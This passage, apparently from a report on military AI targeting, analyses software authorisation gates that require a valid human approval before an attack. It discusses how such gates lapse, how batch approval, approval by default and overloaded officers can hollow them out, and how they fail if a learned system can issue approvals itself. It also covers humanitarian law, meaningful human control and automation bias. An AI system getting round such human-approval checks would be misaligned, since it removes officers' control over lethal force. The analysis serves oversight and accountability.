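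The names given to these constraints also matter. Sharkey borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned colleagues against naming parts of a program after what they hoped it would do. McDermott suggested calling a module "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. Sharkey compares the constraints to a thermostat that the law forces a negligent care-home owner to install, which nobody would call ethical even though it keeps the residents warm.

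Constraint software can record which constraint blocked a proposal, and it can just as easily list what it checked in a proposal that passed. An officer's screen could show that list instead of a label such as "cleared". For a building, the entry might read: "Not on the no-strike list of 3 March. Inside the permitted area. Estimated deaths below the ceiling. Not assessed: current use of the building, military advantage, proportionality."

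## How software can make human authorisation a condition of attack

A screen that lists what the software has not assessed leaves those questions to the officer, but the attack could still go ahead before anyone answers them. An authorisation gate prevents this. It is a constraint like those a shield enforces, except that its condition is a human decision: no engagement may begin unless a valid approval for it exists. In temporal logic, with *x* standing for one particular attack, the rule is

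G(execute(*x*) → valid_approval(*x*)),

or "at every step, if the system executes attack *x*, a valid approval of *x* exists".

The rule that an officer must approve an attack is easier for software to check than most rules of war. Software can look up the approval in a database, whereas a camera may not show whether a man is surrendering. If the record is missing or the database does not respond, the software treats the condition as false and the attack does not happen.

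The difficulty lies in the word "valid". Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, wrote a similar rule for software that plans medical evacuation flights. In simplified form it reads

launch(*m*) → ⊖(clearance(*m*)) ∧ ⊖(authority(*m*)),

where ⊖ means "at some point within a set time before now". Because *m* stands for one mission, clearance for a different flight does not count. An attack needs a stricter rule, since the target and its surroundings can change even while the approval is recent.

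### What an approval covers and when it lapses

An officer who approves an attack has judged that a particular object is a military objective, and that a particular expected harm is not excessive compared with what the attack would gain. The approval should record the facts behind that judgement and lapse when any of them changes.

| What the approval states | Example of a change that ends it |
|---|---|
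| The target | Analysts reclassify the object or lose track of it |
| The place | The target leaves the stated area |
| The means | Planners substitute another weapon |
| The time window | The window closes before release |
| The estimate of civilian harm | Staff or software revise the estimate |
| The named officer | The officer withdraws the approval or hands over command |

The items depend on each other. A different weapon may have a wider blast, and a lorry that stood in an empty field may now be beside a market. Once one item changes, nobody has judged the new combination. The proposal should go back for a second review even when the estimate of civilian harm falls, because the lower number may only mean that a sensor no longer detects a house.

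Engineers can enforce this by storing the approved record and comparing it with current data just before release. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which deals with software agents in ordinary workflows, proposes single-use approvals that become invalid if the target or the system's state changes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) also ties an approval to the versions of the evidence that the reviewer saw, so a corrected intelligence file would cancel it. But at Minab, the analyst's correction never reached the targeting database, so a gate that checked only the database would have detected nothing.

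The time window matters even when nobody reports a change. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated civilian systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. They took actions that a checker had correctly approved and tested them against the system's state eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent had become unacceptable, although nobody had tampered with the systems. The percentages do not transfer to war, where conditions and timescales differ, but approvals can go out of date wherever time passes between approval and action.

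Shraga and colleagues reduced these rates to between 0 and 1.8 per cent by giving each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent rate of change.

In an invented example, an approval requires every civilian vehicle to be at least 500 metres from the target. The nearest is 900 metres away, and that distance has been changing by 100 metres a minute. The approval therefore lasts (900 − 500) / 100 = 4 minutes. The four minutes start when the sensor records the scene, so if the officer takes three minutes to decide, one minute remains. A car that suddenly speeds up can still come within 500 metres before the approval expires, so the gate also needs a new observation of the target.

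### The states of a proposal

A gate has to track where each proposal stands. Eight states are enough.

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The ranking system has put the attack forward |
| Filtered | The shield has found no broken constraint |
| Reviewed | The authorising officer has examined the file |
| Approved | The officer has approved this exact attack |
| Rechecked | The approval still matches current information just before release |
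| Executed | The unit has released the weapon |
| Cancelled | A constraint, a person or a changed fact has stopped the attack |
| Expired | The time allowed for review or release has run out |

A proposal moves through the first six states in order and cannot skip one. At any point before execution it can become cancelled or expired. Both states are final, so anyone who still wants the attack must submit a new proposal. If the officer edits a proposal, for example by choosing another weapon, the edited version must also be submitted as a new proposal, because the shield checked only the original.

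In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, a human approval updates the system's records, and the software then evaluates the proposed action again instead of executing it directly. The officer's consent is necessary, but a constraint that has become relevant since the approval can still block the action.

The permission itself also needs a state, so that nobody can use it twice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission that begins as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". The software issues it only if every required piece of evidence is valid, and blocks the action if any evidence is missing, outdated, conflicting or of unknown status.

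Wu and colleagues, who all work for the same security company, tested their design on financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use one permission at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, an attempt to use a permission coincided with an attempt to revoke it. Each trial ended in one valid final state, which could be "consumed", meaning that the permission had been used. A gate can prevent a cancelled permission from releasing a weapon, but it cannot make a cancellation effective once the permission has been used.

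### One proposal from ranking to cancellation

The following example is entirely invented. At 10:00 a ranking system scores 60 vehicles and ranks a lorry second, with a score of 0.85. The shield removes the top-ranked vehicle because it is parked beside a listed clinic. The lorry is inside the permitted area and away from any listed site, and software estimates that an attack would kill no civilians. The proposal to attack the lorry is now filtered, meaning that it has passed the shield's checks.

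The file reaches the authorising officer at 10:05. Her screen lists the checks that the lorry has passed, and marks its current use, the military advantage and proportionality as "not assessed". She asks what the lorry is doing. Analysts obtain an image taken at 10:12 that shows soldiers loading ammunition, and she reviews the file with a legal adviser. At 10:20 she approves an attack on this lorry, at this place, with one specified weapon, before 10:35. She bases the approval on an estimate of zero civilian deaths.

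At 10:28 the unit reports that it is ready, which starts the second check. The officer, the weapon, the place and the time still match the approval. But an image from 10:27 shows that a civilian minibus has stopped beside the lorry, and the estimate rises from zero to six deaths. The approval lapses and the software marks the proposal as cancelled. The gate releases the weapon only if every item matches, so nobody has to order a stop.

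The minibus drives away at 10:31, four minutes before the original window would have closed. The approval does not become valid again, because some passengers may have got out and the officer has not assessed an attack with people on foot near the lorry. She would need a new image and a new proposal.

The second check would fail if the software missed the minibus. At the 5 per cent miss rate used in the earlier example, this would happen in one such arrival in 20, unless a person also looked at the image. The check would also fail if the minibus arrived at 10:29. It should therefore come as late as possible, and someone should watch the target for as long as the unit can still call off the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, says the delay between a user's decision and a remote weapon's response ranges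 from milliseconds to minutes. If the delay lasts minutes, a person can see the minibus and still be unable to stop the attack.

### When communications fail

Suppose the link between headquarters and the unit had failed at 10:25. The unit would have the approval, but no cancellation from headquarters could reach it. The designers have to decide in advance whether the gate blocks the attack in that case or lets it continue under the last approval.

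Software can make "no attack" the default by requiring a fresh confirmation over a working link before release. A weapon already in flight needs an equivalent safeguard, and Boulanin and colleagues list functions that make it stop, return to a set area or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted limits. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), similarly calls for a weapon to end an engagement or seek further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement in the intended time.

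Under this default, an enemy who jams the link can stop the attack, and soldiers who need support may not get it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, accept that a system which stops whenever a model is unavailable may be safer, but call it brittle if the force has nothing to use instead. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes robot control software whose failure halts all actions, and acknowledges that halting can itself cause failures when time is short.

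Continuing under the last approval avoids these drawbacks, but jamming or an ordinary fault then prevents headquarters from stopping the attack. The force still has a duty to cancel, but an officer who learns that the target is civilian cannot do so. The danger grows with time. If civilian vehicles reach a place at random, once an hour on average (an invented rate), the chance that at least one arrives is 8 per cent within five minutes and 63 per cent within an hour.

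A compromise is to store the approval on the weapon with a short expiry time and run some checks on board. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes devices that block any manoeuvre outside set limits, with or without a link. Such checks work well for limits on time and place, but are much worse at detecting that the vehicle in view is an ambulance and not the approved lorry. Continuing an attack without a link is therefore easiest to defend when the approval lasts only a few minutes and civilians are very unlikely to be present, as in a closed area at sea.

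Some defensive weapons cannot wait for an officer to authorise each shot. Boulanin and colleagues note that existing autonomous weapons typically deal with threats such as incoming missiles, which leave too little time for a person to decide. A person can instead authorise the weapon's activation, its area and its target types. For an attack planned over hours, however, "no attack" is the better default, because the force can usually try again later.

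### Batch approval, approval by default and overloaded officers

A gate can satisfy its formula and still allow attacks that nobody has considered, most simply when one approval covers many attacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of civilian AI agents, found products in which users approve a batch of actions, a whole plan or a whole session, and some with an "always allow" option. Designers do this partly because people tire of answering prompts. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a program that edits files.

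Batch approval is much more dangerous for attacks. Suppose an officer receives a batch of 50 proposals, three of which are wrong, and opens five at random before approving them all. There is a 72 per cent chance that she opens none of the three wrong ones. The software then records 50 valid approvals. Batching does less harm if the software only groups related files on the screen and the officer still has to decide on each one.

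If an officer approves a category of target, such as "any lorry of this type in this area today", software selects the individual lorries. The arrangement then meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though a person approved the category. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an ICRC legal adviser argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the time of use. An officer who approved the category in the morning could not have known about a minibus that arrived in the afternoon.

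The same objection applies to a more elaborate safeguard in *Law at the Speed of AI*. For certain types of engagement, every designated officer's separate system must return an "allow" verdict, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force. But software produces these verdicts by applying rules of engagement and the commander's intent, which people have written down beforehand. Two officers' systems can therefore both allow an attack that neither officer has seen. A force could keep this safeguard and also require each officer to approve the particular attack.

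Under approval by default, the software announces an attack and proceeds unless someone objects within, say, 15 minutes, so an officer's silence counts as approval. Suppose an officer receives 12 proposals every hour and needs 15 minutes to review each one. She can review only four, and the other eight attacks go ahead unexamined. Those eight would not happen if unanswered proposals expired instead.

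Boulanin and colleagues treat a weapon that attacks unless its user vetoes the attack as autonomous. Like Blanchard and Bruun, they add that a weapon may be autonomous in effect if its user merely rubber-stamps attacks. *Trust Is Not a Score* rules out approval by default. It does not count a pending review as approval, nor does it count assigning a reviewer who has no time to do the work.

The officer with 12 proposals an hour may be in that position because her force has given her too many systems to supervise. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

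people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer.

One vehicle with one payload needs three people, and ten such vehicles need 21. The formula concerns safe operation, so it does not show how many attacks one officer can judge, but it does suggest that a plan for one person to supervise ten armed vehicles leaves out most of the work. Software can help by limiting how many proposals reach an officer each hour. The limit should be based on how long a proper review takes, because basing it on how many attacks a headquarters wants would put the officer under pressure again.

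### What tests of approval gates have shown

Several recent designs for armed forces include a gate but do not test it. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, require human approval before any recommendation can affect the Brazilian forces' weapons, but they have not built a prototype. Wei and Shu require that a model's output can never trigger force by itself and that officers can reject it without disrupting the rest of the system, but their argument is entirely conceptual. *Law at the Speed of AI* illustrates its on-device checks with a fictional rescue drone and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

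Kekatos and colleagues tested shielding on simulated evacuation and supply missions. In one test, a planner that had no information about the rules on sharing patients' records handled 400 evacuations. It broke the rules in 77 per cent of them without a shield and in none with one. With the shield, it delivered the record in 85 per cent of missions, down from 100 per cent, because no permitted facility was within reach in the rest. The approval at issue was permission to share a record. In the researchers' hand-written test cases, every flight had its clearance and launch authority, so the clause most like an authorisation gate never had to block anything.

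*Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested a gate more directly, on a simulated robot in a space shared with people. The gate blocked every risky action that lacked human approval, while all such actions went ahead when it was removed. However, no people took part in the test, and the software generated the approvals at random, so the gate achieved this result without anyone making a decision.

A gate can therefore prove that no attack took place without a valid approval on record, provided that every route to the weapon passes through it and that the learned system cannot issue approvals itself. Kekatos and colleagues found both conditions easy to get wrong. When both hold, the software itself enforces the learned system's advisory role, which no longer depends on a statement in the manual. Wu and colleagues state that their gate does not establish that the evidence was true, that the recorded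 intention matched what the person wanted, or that the action had the right result.

A gate also cannot prove that the officer judged the attack. Braga and colleagues propose recording how often officers overrule the system and how long they take to approve. An approval two seconds after the file opened is strong evidence that nobody read it, but one that took ten minutes might reflect either a careful review or a file left open while the officer dealt with something else.

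## What human authorisation must guarantee under humanitarian law

Under Additional Protocol I, duties fall on the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack, whatever tools they use. The Protocol contains no rule on approving a machine's output, so a valid approval in a database does not make an attack lawful unless the approving officer has met the duties in Article 57.

Those duties also determine what an approval must contain. Ranking systems bear most directly on the duty to verify targets.

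### What it takes to verify a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the target about to be struck is the one described in the information gathered. Sari calls this last task individuation. Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal decision, and Sari derives the other tasks from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and national military manuals.

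A ranking system helps mainly with gathering information. In the invented lorry example, the score of 0.85 was a reason to look more closely. The image of soldiers loading ammunition supported the legal decision, and someone still had to confirm at 10:28 that the vehicle in view was the same lorry.

The duty to verify applies to each particular person or object. Sari points out that even if every rocket launcher is a military objective, the object on the sensor may be an ordinary lorry. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, international judges likewise looked for credible intelligence about the specific target. They found none, so asserting that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was no defence. An officer who approves "everyone in this district who scores above 0.9" has not verified any of the individual people that approval covers.

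When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that these duties could realistically bind only senior commanders. Most states now reject that limit. Under the British manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, and depends on whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, the duties bind an authorising officer who can refuse, and arguably a staff officer who chooses the threshold of a ranking system.

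The attacker's duty to do "everything feasible" is a duty of conduct. The negotiators rejected a draft that required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military, because nobody could promise that result. Precautions are feasible if they are practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander may consider the danger to a reconnaissance patrol or a shortage of drones, but neither would excuse skipping a two-minute check that endangers nobody, such as opening a recent satellite image of a building in Minab.

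States and commentators differ on how certain the attacker must be. Sari collects these standards:

| Source | Certainty required before an attack |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol (1987) | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The presumption of civilian status applies only if doubt is substantial |
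| United States | An honest belief in good faith, which excludes mere speculation |

The hypothetical list on which 27 per cent of the people were combatants fails even the Norwegian test, the only one here that implies a numerical threshold. The better list, at 65 per cent, would pass if only that percentage mattered. Passing would not by itself make an attack lawful, because Norway treats this probability as a necessary condition for an attack, not a sufficient one.

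Sari rejects a fixed threshold of certainty and argues that how certain an attacker must be depends on the military advantage and the risk from a mistake. This approach explains why a soldier under fire may act on less evidence than a planner with a week to prepare, but it also lets an attacker tolerate more doubt about a target he badly wants. A force can limit that danger by having someone other than the person who wants the attack assess the evidence of the target's identity.

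### What follows for the approval

The officer must know what the target is, where it is, and why it is currently a military objective. She must also know the limits of the system that proposed it. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC holds that users must understand the sensors, the target profile, and the effects of weather, time of day and enemy deception. It compares using a weapon without this understanding to firing blind. Its paper does not cover decision support systems, where the officer still chooses the target herself. But to assess a detector's report on a foggy morning, she too must know how the detector performs in fog.

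The person authorising an attack needs to know what the system's score measures, which data it came from, how often it has been wrong in similar conditions and what it leaves out. She doesn't need to understand the mathematics, but if the supplier cannot or will not tell her these things, she has little basis for relying on the score.

Verification must also rest on more than the score. The first feasible precaution listed in the US manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. A check is independent only if it could reveal the model's mistakes, so an analyst adds little by rereading the phone records that produced the score.

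Suppose analysts check the invented list of 1,800 combatants and 4,900 civilians against a second source. If the source's errors are unrelated to the model's, it might confirm 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the civilians as combatants. That would leave 1,620 combatants and 245 civilians on the list, raising the share of combatants from 27 to 87 per cent. If the source relies on the same records as the model and confirms everyone, the share stays at 27 per cent, although every file now shows two confirmations.

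The officer must judge proportionality for the specific attack the force will make. She needs to know what the force expects the attack to achieve, who is likely to be nearby and whether another time or weapon would reduce the harm. She cannot know these things for a whole category of targets.

The treaty sets no minimum review time, but an officer without time to read the file, ask a question and get an answer cannot do everything that would otherwise be feasible. In deliberate targeting, a force would struggle to justify a shortage of time caused by its own daily quota.

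An officer can fulfil the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack only if she has a real power to refuse. She lacks that power if refusing would damage her career, or if headquarters would send the file to a colleague who approves everything. In either case, whoever designed the arrangement has in effect made the decision, and the duty falls on that person too.

The officer's duties continue after approval, because the force must cancel the attack if the facts change. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, placing a target on an approved list does not complete verification, and the British manual requires constant review of target lists. The officer therefore also needs a working way to stop the attack.

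### When it is reasonable to rely on a machine

Humanitarian law does not require officers to check everything themselves, which would be impossible. The standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this approach to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him of the charge concerning that devastation because the danger had seemed real to him. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the standard for judging proportionality.

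This standard can favour using software. Sari notes that the attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available to obtain reliable information. If a well-tested detector detects children in a building, an officer who ignores it would struggle to defend her decision. Relying on software becomes unreasonable when the officer knows, or should know, that she cannot answer the legal question from its output, that the software has failed in similar conditions, or that an easy check would expose a mistake.

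The case for reliance is strongest for a well-tested detector of tanks. A working enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising it settles most of the legal question, and an analyst can usually confirm the identification from an image. But the test results still have to apply where the force uses the detector. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a front with 50 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, about 99 per cent of its detections would be tanks, but on a road with five tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, only about 19 per cent would be.

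An officer can reasonably rely on a detector to identify a tank, but not to determine whether attacking it would be lawful. Even if the detection is correct, the tank may be a wreck whose destruction would bring no military advantage, its crew may be surrendering, or it may be parked beside a block of flats.

Reliance on a score is much harder to justify when the score is for membership of an armed group, because membership can't be seen in an image and the word covers several legal positions. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance treats members of a non-state armed group as targetable if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. The United States takes a broader view of membership. Neither approach makes a man targetable just because his phone records resemble those of fighters.

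In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities, and described the burden on the army as heavy. Under the US manual, being a male of military age is not enough by itself to justify an attack. Abraham's source on Lavender described a 20-second check, mainly of whether the target was a man. That check would therefore have done almost nothing to meet the law's requirements.

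Analysts can reasonably use a membership score to decide whom to investigate. Before any attack, the officer would need independent evidence of what the person does. Someone would also have to confirm that the person in view is the one in the file, because even when a phone is correctly linked to its owner, his brother may be carrying it. Norway's manual requires this confirmation again if the attackers lose sight of the person.

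**An estimate of civilian harm.** Software can combine building plans, blast effects and population data better than an officer can in her head, so she can reasonably start from its estimate. But a single number can leave out facts she needs. Suppose one building always has four caretakers inside, and another is empty nine days in ten but holds 40 people on the tenth. If an attack would kill everyone inside, both have an expected toll of four. Checking that the second building is empty, or waiting until it is, could avoid those deaths, but the officer will not know to do either if her screen shows only "4".

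The estimate also depends on whom the software counts as a civilian. Suppose ten people are near a target, and the software classifies six young men among them as fighters and the other four people as civilians. If five of the six men are also civilians, the correct civilian count is nine. Overstating the number of fighters therefore makes an attack look both more valuable and less harmful to the officer, who sees only the resulting estimate.

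Software that recommends an attack as "proportionate" changes the officer's reasoning further. She would otherwise have to ask what the attack is for and whether that purpose justifies killing these people, but she may now ask only whether she has grounds to overrule software that learned from other cases.

Commanders already follow the recommendations of staff and legal advisers, but following software is different. A commander can ask an adviser which facts she relied on and what would change her mind, and she is answerable for the reply. A language model can also give reasons on request, but they may not describe how it produced its answer. Software is more useful in this task when it supplies facts and ranges, such as the number of people usually present at each hour, and leaves the verdict to the officer.

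### Does the law require a human decision for each attack?

So far a person has approved each attack. Lawyers disagree, mainly in the debate about autonomous weapons, on whether the law requires this. If it does, a force can never lawfully remove the authorisation gate. Otherwise, the gate may still be the best way to comply, but a better machine could one day replace it.

The ICRC holds that humans cannot delegate the legal determination to machines. It argues that only people can "plan or decide upon" an attack, as Article 57 puts it, and that the rules by their nature require judgements about status, intention and value that depend on context and that no formula can fully capture. Machines may still perform technical tasks. The ICRC does not require a person to approve every shot, because it accepts an assessment of all possible strikes in advance if strict limits on targets, area and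 duration make one possible.

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 argues that the law requires human legal judgement about the specific objective at the time of the attack, and that programming this judgement into a machine abandons human agency. The lawyer Damian Copeland points to words in the Protocol, such as "recognise" and "doubt", that seem to presuppose a human mind.

Sari begins his reply by explaining what it means to select a target. Selection takes place over many steps of the targeting cycle, some for establishing what an object is and others for deciding what to do about it. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last steps, so humans and machines always share the work of selecting its target.

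He illustrates this with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radar signals. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, load their signatures and set the certainty required for a match. The weapon then searches its area, matches a signal and dives on the source. It therefore performs part of the verification, including the final confirmation of the specific target.

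Sari also imagines a wider use of another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250 guided bomb. Normally, the pilot assigns each bomb a target. In Sari's scenario, the bomb searches for several types of vehicle, ranks those it finds and chooses among them. It recognises them by learned features that serve as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so more depends on how good those proxies are.

Sari bases his main argument against the ICRC on these examples. When a person activates a weapon that selects its own targets, no specific target exists yet, so nobody can confirm one. If the law reserved every legal determination to humans, all such weapons would be unlawful. The scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari concludes that the ICRC and these states must abandon the claim that machines may never make a legal assessment.

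On his reading, Article 57 establishes who owes the duty but not how they must perform it. He adds that the equally authentic French text, *ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque*, is not confined to natural persons. A machine can respect the presumption of civilian status without feeling doubt if it does not fire when its confidence is too low. Other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires human involvement where people can verify a target more reliably than the machine. But a force may delegate all four tasks to the machine if it verifies targets well enough and human involvement would destroy the military advantage.

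The argument defeats any claim that a person must always confirm the final target, unless one also accepts that such weapons are unlawful. It is less effective against the ICRC's position in the narrow settings the ICRC would allow. If a weapon can strike only radars on warships in a stretch of sea without civilian vessels, a user can judge in advance that anything it strikes will be a lawful target. Sari would object that this is still a judgement about a category, but the category contains no civilian object that the weapon could strike by mistake.

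His answer on doubt is also incomplete. A model can assign high confidence to an object unlike anything in its training data, and a confidence threshold would then let the attack proceed. A reasonable commander would doubt the machine as well as the target. Someone has to look for signs that the machine is operating in conditions where its confidence is unreliable.

The best argument for allowing any means that works is that the law exists to protect people. If a machine mistakes civilians for combatants less often than tired officers do, more civilians will die if the law insists on the officers. This argument depends on measured error rates for people and machines in similar conditions, and in the published 2024 comparison for Maven, human analysts did much better. The argument also works better for recognising objects than for judging proportionality, which has no set of correct answers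 against which to count errors.

Sari accepts that proportionality is a problem for autonomous weapons, because nobody can judge the harm from an attack before its target is chosen. A force could refer that judgement back to a person, automate it, or have the weapon break off the attack whenever civilians are at risk. He reports near-universal agreement that current systems cannot make the judgement themselves.

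The two sides therefore agree more in practice than in principle. For a planned attack on a person or a building in a town, the ICRC's reading always requires human judgement, and Sari's usually does because human judgement is feasible and more reliable. They disagree most about cases where a machine can verify targets well and there is no time for a person to help. A learned system that ranks targets days in advance leaves time for human judgement, so its authorisation gate has a sound legal basis on either reading.

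### Meaningful human control

In 2013, the civil-society group Article 36 proposed *meaningful human control* as a requirement for weapons. The phrase expresses the idea that a person who merely presses a button does not control an attack. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025) describes how the term became central to debates on military AI. Many states have adopted it, but others sharply disagree, and no treaty on the law of attack contains it.

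The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the phrase more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. Under *tracking*, the whole system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under *tracing*, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

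The gate in the lorry example partly satisfies tracking, because it cancels the attack if the software detects a civilian minibus arriving. Although the record would name the officer who approved the attack, tracing fails if that officer never learned that the detector misses vehicles at night, the engineer who knew this didn't know how the force would use the detector, and nobody else understood both.

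Direct control by an operator is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. A defensive weapon might meet them without a human decision on each shot, while an officer who approves files she cannot understand would not. The conditions are therefore a poor basis for requiring a person at every decision point. They are more useful in design, because they extend scrutiny to training, interfaces and how knowledge is divided between engineers and officers. Article 57 already requires much of this from those who plan attacks, but it does not directly address an engineer who finished work years earlier.

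Kgomosotho warns that new terms, even when well intended, can weaken existing law. His example is "unintended engagements", which the US directive on autonomous weapons defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive's aim is to minimise them. Kgomosotho argues that most, if not all, would be indiscriminate attacks, which the law forbids outright, and that "minimise" implies some are acceptable.

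This criticism is fair when a force activates a weapon knowing that it cannot distinguish troop carriers from buses, but it goes too far when a careful attacker makes a reasonable mistake. Such an attack is directed at what the attacker had good reason to think was a military objective, and the duty to verify targets is a duty of conduct. A civilian can therefore die in an attack that broke no rule, which limits what any system of responsibility can achieve afterwards.

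### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

Suppose a commander adopts a ranking system that he knows is wrong about one name in ten. An authorising officer spends 20 seconds on a file with a score of 0.92 and approves an attack on a house. The man inside is a teacher, and the force could easily have found this out. The state may have broken its duty to verify the target, but that breach alone would not be enough to convict a particular person of a war crime.

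The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Its general rule on intent covers someone who means to cause a result or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The officer believed that the teacher was a fighter, so she probably lacked that intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a wider standard in *Galić*, holding that attacking civilians "wilfully" included doing so recklessly. An officer who approved hundreds of files without reading them would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard.

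The commander knew less about this house but more about how many errors to expect overall. If he orders 1,000 attacks from the list, he can expect about 100 to be aimed at the wrong people. A prosecutor could argue that he was aware that civilians would be attacked in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that he directed every attack at fighters and regretted the errors. Courts have not settled whether knowledge of an error rate is enough.

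Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their command, including crimes they should have known about. This doctrine does not easily fill the gap, because if the officer lacked the intent for a crime, there is no crime by that officer for the commander to prevent or punish, and software is not a subordinate who can commit one. Kgomosotho cautions against redefining "commander" or "command responsibility" for AI in ways that depart from established criminal law.

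The developer is usually further from the decision. An engineer who builds a general tool does not plan an attack, and under the Rome Statute an accomplice is normally liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A contractor who adjusts the threshold at headquarters during operations is in a different position, because they may have real discretion over who becomes a target. A company that hides a known fault could face other claims, although American contractors have strong defences against civil suits over equipment built to government specifications.

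This gap predates learned systems. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. The US military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that these were not war crimes because nobody had intended to strike a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Learned systems can make such cases more common by dividing the relevant knowledge among more people, each of whom can truthfully say they did not know enough.

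The standard reply is that the state remains responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that an individual had criminal intent. In the hypothetical case, the state would be responsible for the combined failure of the threshold, the 20-second review and the missing check. The UN mission on Iran likewise based its finding about Minab on what the United States had failed to verify, and the use of software would not have been a defence.

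State responsibility covers only violations, however, and not every wrongful result is a violation. If everyone involved took all feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the teacher's family may have no legal claim, although some forces make voluntary payments. Even after a clear violation, the family usually depends on its own government to press the case, or on the attacking state to admit what happened. Few international courts can hear such a dispute unless the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction.

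## How well people judge machine recommendations to attack

The duty to verify a target protects civilians only if the officer can tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves an attack on a family home because it came near the top of a list. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The officials' account of Minab includes an error of omission, since some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and it flagged nothing.

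The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is known to be more reliable. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) recounts two well-known examples. Dzindolet and colleagues asked people whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier. People preferred their own answers even though a decision aid did better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw a forecasting mistake lost more trust in the forecaster if it was an algorithm than if it was a human.

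### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice about killing. In their first experiment, 135 students each flew a simulated armed drone to 12 places. At each place, eight aerial photographs appeared one after another for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the student answered, a humanoid robot gave its own opinion. The student then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

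The robot did not analyse the photographs. It agreed with the student in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the student was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and told the students that the final decisions were theirs.

When the robot agreed, students almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, their decision about whether to kill went against their first identification. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen.

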